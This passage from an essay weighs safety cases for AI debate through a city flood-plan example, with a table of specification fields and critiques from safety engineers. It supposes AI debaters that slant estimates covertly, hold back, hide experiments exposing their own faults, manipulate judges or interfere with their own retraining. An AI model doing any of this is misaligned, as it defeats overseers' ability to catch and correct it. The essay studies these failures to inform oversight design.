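The company would also hold several debates about each finished paper, and use the paper only if it passed them all. Suppose each debate has a 20% chance of missing a false claim. Five independent debates would all miss it about once in 3,000 times. But if the first debate misses the claim because of a blind spot that all the judges share, the other four will miss it too.

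In the online discussion, one of the sketch's co-authors agreed that the claim about harm was the weakest of the four. The AI might persuade someone to break the rules of the set-up, or interfere with its own retraining. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted too little of the practice behind it. Safety engineers start listing hazards before they build a system and revise the safety case until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly tried to justify releasing a system that already exists. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of careful decisions throughout their design, not merely because test flights didn't crash.

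This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to many others, since its main evidence is about how developers train the AI. But it barely covers decisions made before debate training, such as whether to build a model that capable at all.

A safety case can also give false confidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that AIs doing alignment research could produce a badly misleading case even if none of them is trying to sabotage it, because the AIs' mistakes may be harder for people to spot than human mistakes. UK AISI expects theoretical guarantees to be only one part of a safety case, alongside tests of how a model behaves and studies of its internal workings.

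There is also little experience to draw on. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using this kind of oversight in production. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* mentions what may be the closest example, a large training run for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticised proofs and another criticised the criticisms.

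### Filling in the fields

The city's complete specification has twelve fields, covering what a developer must prove in a safety case and the rules of the procedure itself. The table gives the entries for the flood plan, once as a debate and once as a thousand-year deliberation. An entry is marked "Today" if the city could write it now, "Value judgement" if the city could write it only by deciding what it cares about, and "Not yet" if nobody knows how to write an adequate one. An entry with several parts gets the mark for its hardest part.

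| Field | Debate | Mark | Thousand-year deliberation | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covered | Would the plan keep the centre dry in a 1-in-200-year flood without harming the village downstream? | Value judgement | Should the city approve the plan? | Today |
| Reference process | Three engineers study the plan for a week without AI | Today | A description of the residents and their thinking that an AI could follow | Not yet |
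| Who judges, and how the city picks them | Engineers chosen by lot from 200 who have no ties to contractors | Today | A hundred people chosen by lot, from the city alone or from the village too | Value judgement |
| What people may say and show | Claims of up to 150 words with page numbers; the judge may open any page | Today | A library with a set reading order, and no AI | Value judgement |
| Verdict rule | The judge rules on the last disputed claim | Today | Each person votes to approve or reject on the last day | Today |
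| Payoffs | The winner gains a point and the loser loses one | Today | The AI gains points for predicting the vote | Not yet |
| Surroundings, length and stopping rule | One afternoon, at most eight rounds, no network connection for the AIs | Today | A town where people stay sane for a thousand years, with a limit on how far their values may move | Not yet |
| Combining verdicts | Five debates with different judges; the plan must win all five | Today | A majority, two-thirds, or nearly everyone | Value judgement |
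| Limit on manipulation | A list of banned tactics, and a rule for tactics not on the list | Not yet | A rule against residents manipulating one another | Not yet |
| Evidence that training worked | Neither debater is holding back | Not yet | The AI reports the verdict it really predicts, not one that people today would like | Not yet |
| Tolerated error rate | One bad plan approved in 1,000 | Value judgement | One wrong prediction in 1,000 | Value judgement |
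| Tests | Compare sealed debate verdicts with the engineers' verdicts after a week | Today | Compare predictions with a finished deliberation | Not yet |

The city could write eight of the debate's entries today, but only two of the deliberation's. Even an entry that is easy to write can be wrong. For example, the city can choose judges by lot, but nobody knows the best way to weight their answers, which UK AISI lists as an open problem. Eight rounds may also be too few, but a longer debate needn't overload the judge. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that a judge can in principle settle a debate about a calculation with a million logic gates by reading about 23 bits of the debate.

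The debate also looks easier partly because its task is easier. The council has already decided which flood to prepare for and that the village matters, and the debate only has to match a week of work by three engineers. If the city wanted the debate to predict what residents would conclude after a thousand years of deliberation, it would first have to describe that deliberation, and the debate's specification would then include all the unfinished entries in the other column.

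Choosing a reference process also involves a trade-off. The city can run the engineers' week and compare it with the debate, but no theorem covers that week because nobody has split the engineers' thinking into steps. The theorems cover the reference process in the sketch if its arguments are stable, but nobody can run that process.

Value judgements aren't necessarily a defect. In the discussion of the sketch, one participant distinguished questions whose true answer is hard to find from questions that have no true answer and require people to decide what they want. More research could help with the first kind. Whether the village gets a vote is a question of the second kind, and for these the city needs to record who decided and why, so that a debate about pumps doesn't settle them by accident.

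### What could go in the manipulation field

Nobody can yet write a complete limit on manipulation, but some partial rules exist. One deals with a debater that slants everything slightly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, in which a debater chooses evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. In a debate made of thousands of small estimates, a debater could shift each estimate too little for the judge to object but still convey a lot through the combined shifts.

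The proposed remedy lets the opponent challenge the average of many estimates. With the constants from doubly-efficient debate, a judge rejects a single estimate if it is off by at least 1/600, but the average error over 100 estimates would have to stay below 1/6,000, a limit ten times stricter. The judge has to check all 100 estimates, and the rule detects only consistent bias in one direction. It would catch a debater who made every cost estimate slightly favourable to levees, but not one who told the story of a flooded school at the right moment.

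*Unexploitable search* considers answers that are individually fine but harmful together. An AI adviser could recommend good experiments every time, for example, while never mentioning those that would expose its own faults. The proposal is a game:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test for bad answers.
2. Alice gives an answer.
3. If the answer passes Bob's test, Alice wins.
4. If it fails, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer of similar quality that passes.

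Alice doesn't know the test, so she does best by varying her answers instead of always serving one hidden purpose. The argument assumes that every bad answer has a good one of similar quality close to it, and even then it guarantees only that at least half of Alice's answers are good.

One critic objected that Bob could also choose tests that fail good answers, which might push a well-behaved AI into giving bad ones. A defender replied that most of Bob's tests would have nothing to do with safety, so a well-behaved AI could stay that way, but the question remains unsettled. The critic preferred to keep the AI's answers close to what a human would write, while the defender thought this would limit the AI to human ability. A city that can already hire human engineers would then have much less reason to use an AI.

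### Whether a specification has to be complete

Demanding a complete specification may be a mistake. No city has complete rules for its council. Cities rely on elections, courts and newspapers, and change rules that fail. The OpenAI team improved its debate rules in the same way, by watching people cheat. Feakins and colleagues also expect engineers to keep revising a safety case for as long as the system is in use. If a debate can't do irreversible harm in the meantime, a city could try it on small decisions, fix what goes wrong, and abandon it if the problems continue.

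This is a good reason to start with maintenance schedules instead of levees. It also suggests that some blank entries can stay blank for a while. For example, the city can find out that debaters keep repeating themselves, and stop them, without a theory of manipulation.

But someone has to notice that a decision was wrong, and the city can't rely on judges for that if the AI has manipulated them. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 errors in a year, and the judges notice 900. The city retrains it, and those 900 stop happening. The next year, no one complains, but the AI still makes the other 100 errors, which the judges still can't see. The AI's record now looks perfect, so the city has more reason than before to trust it with levees. If the AI also learns which mistakes go unnoticed, the number of unnoticed errors may rise.

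A judge's mistaken view may also be hard to correct. In the discussion of the sketch, Dai worried that people easily accept wrong philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. Dai's example was the split between analytic and continental philosophy, whose followers have disagreed for generations. If a debate led a whole council to a mistaken view of what the city owes its neighbours, the council might defend that view against anyone who tried to correct it.

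Irving was more hopeful, and compared human judgement to Newton's physics, which is wrong at very high speeds but works well within limits that physicists know. In a debate, the AI could refuse questions beyond the range where people's judgement has a good record. It would be less useful, but people could rely on its answers. Dai replied that nobody can say precisely where our philosophical theories stop working. Dai seems right about philosophy, but engineers have a record on pumps and soil, so the city could use Irving's approach for much of the flood plan.

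If the conclusion of the thousand-year deliberation defines what is right, it makes less sense to correct the deliberation along the way. Before anyone could stop it in year 600, the city would have to specify what other standard to use, or at least who may decide.

A procedure that people can correct needs a shorter specification, but the city still has to decide in advance who may overrule the debate, what evidence they see, how they can stop it, and which decisions must wait because nobody could reverse them. It could appoint three engineers who never read the debates, let them inspect the pumps and gauges themselves, and allow them to halt construction. Keeping them away from the AI would protect them from direct manipulation without anyone having to define manipulation. But they would also get no help from the AI, so they might find a broken pump but miss a mistake in the river model.
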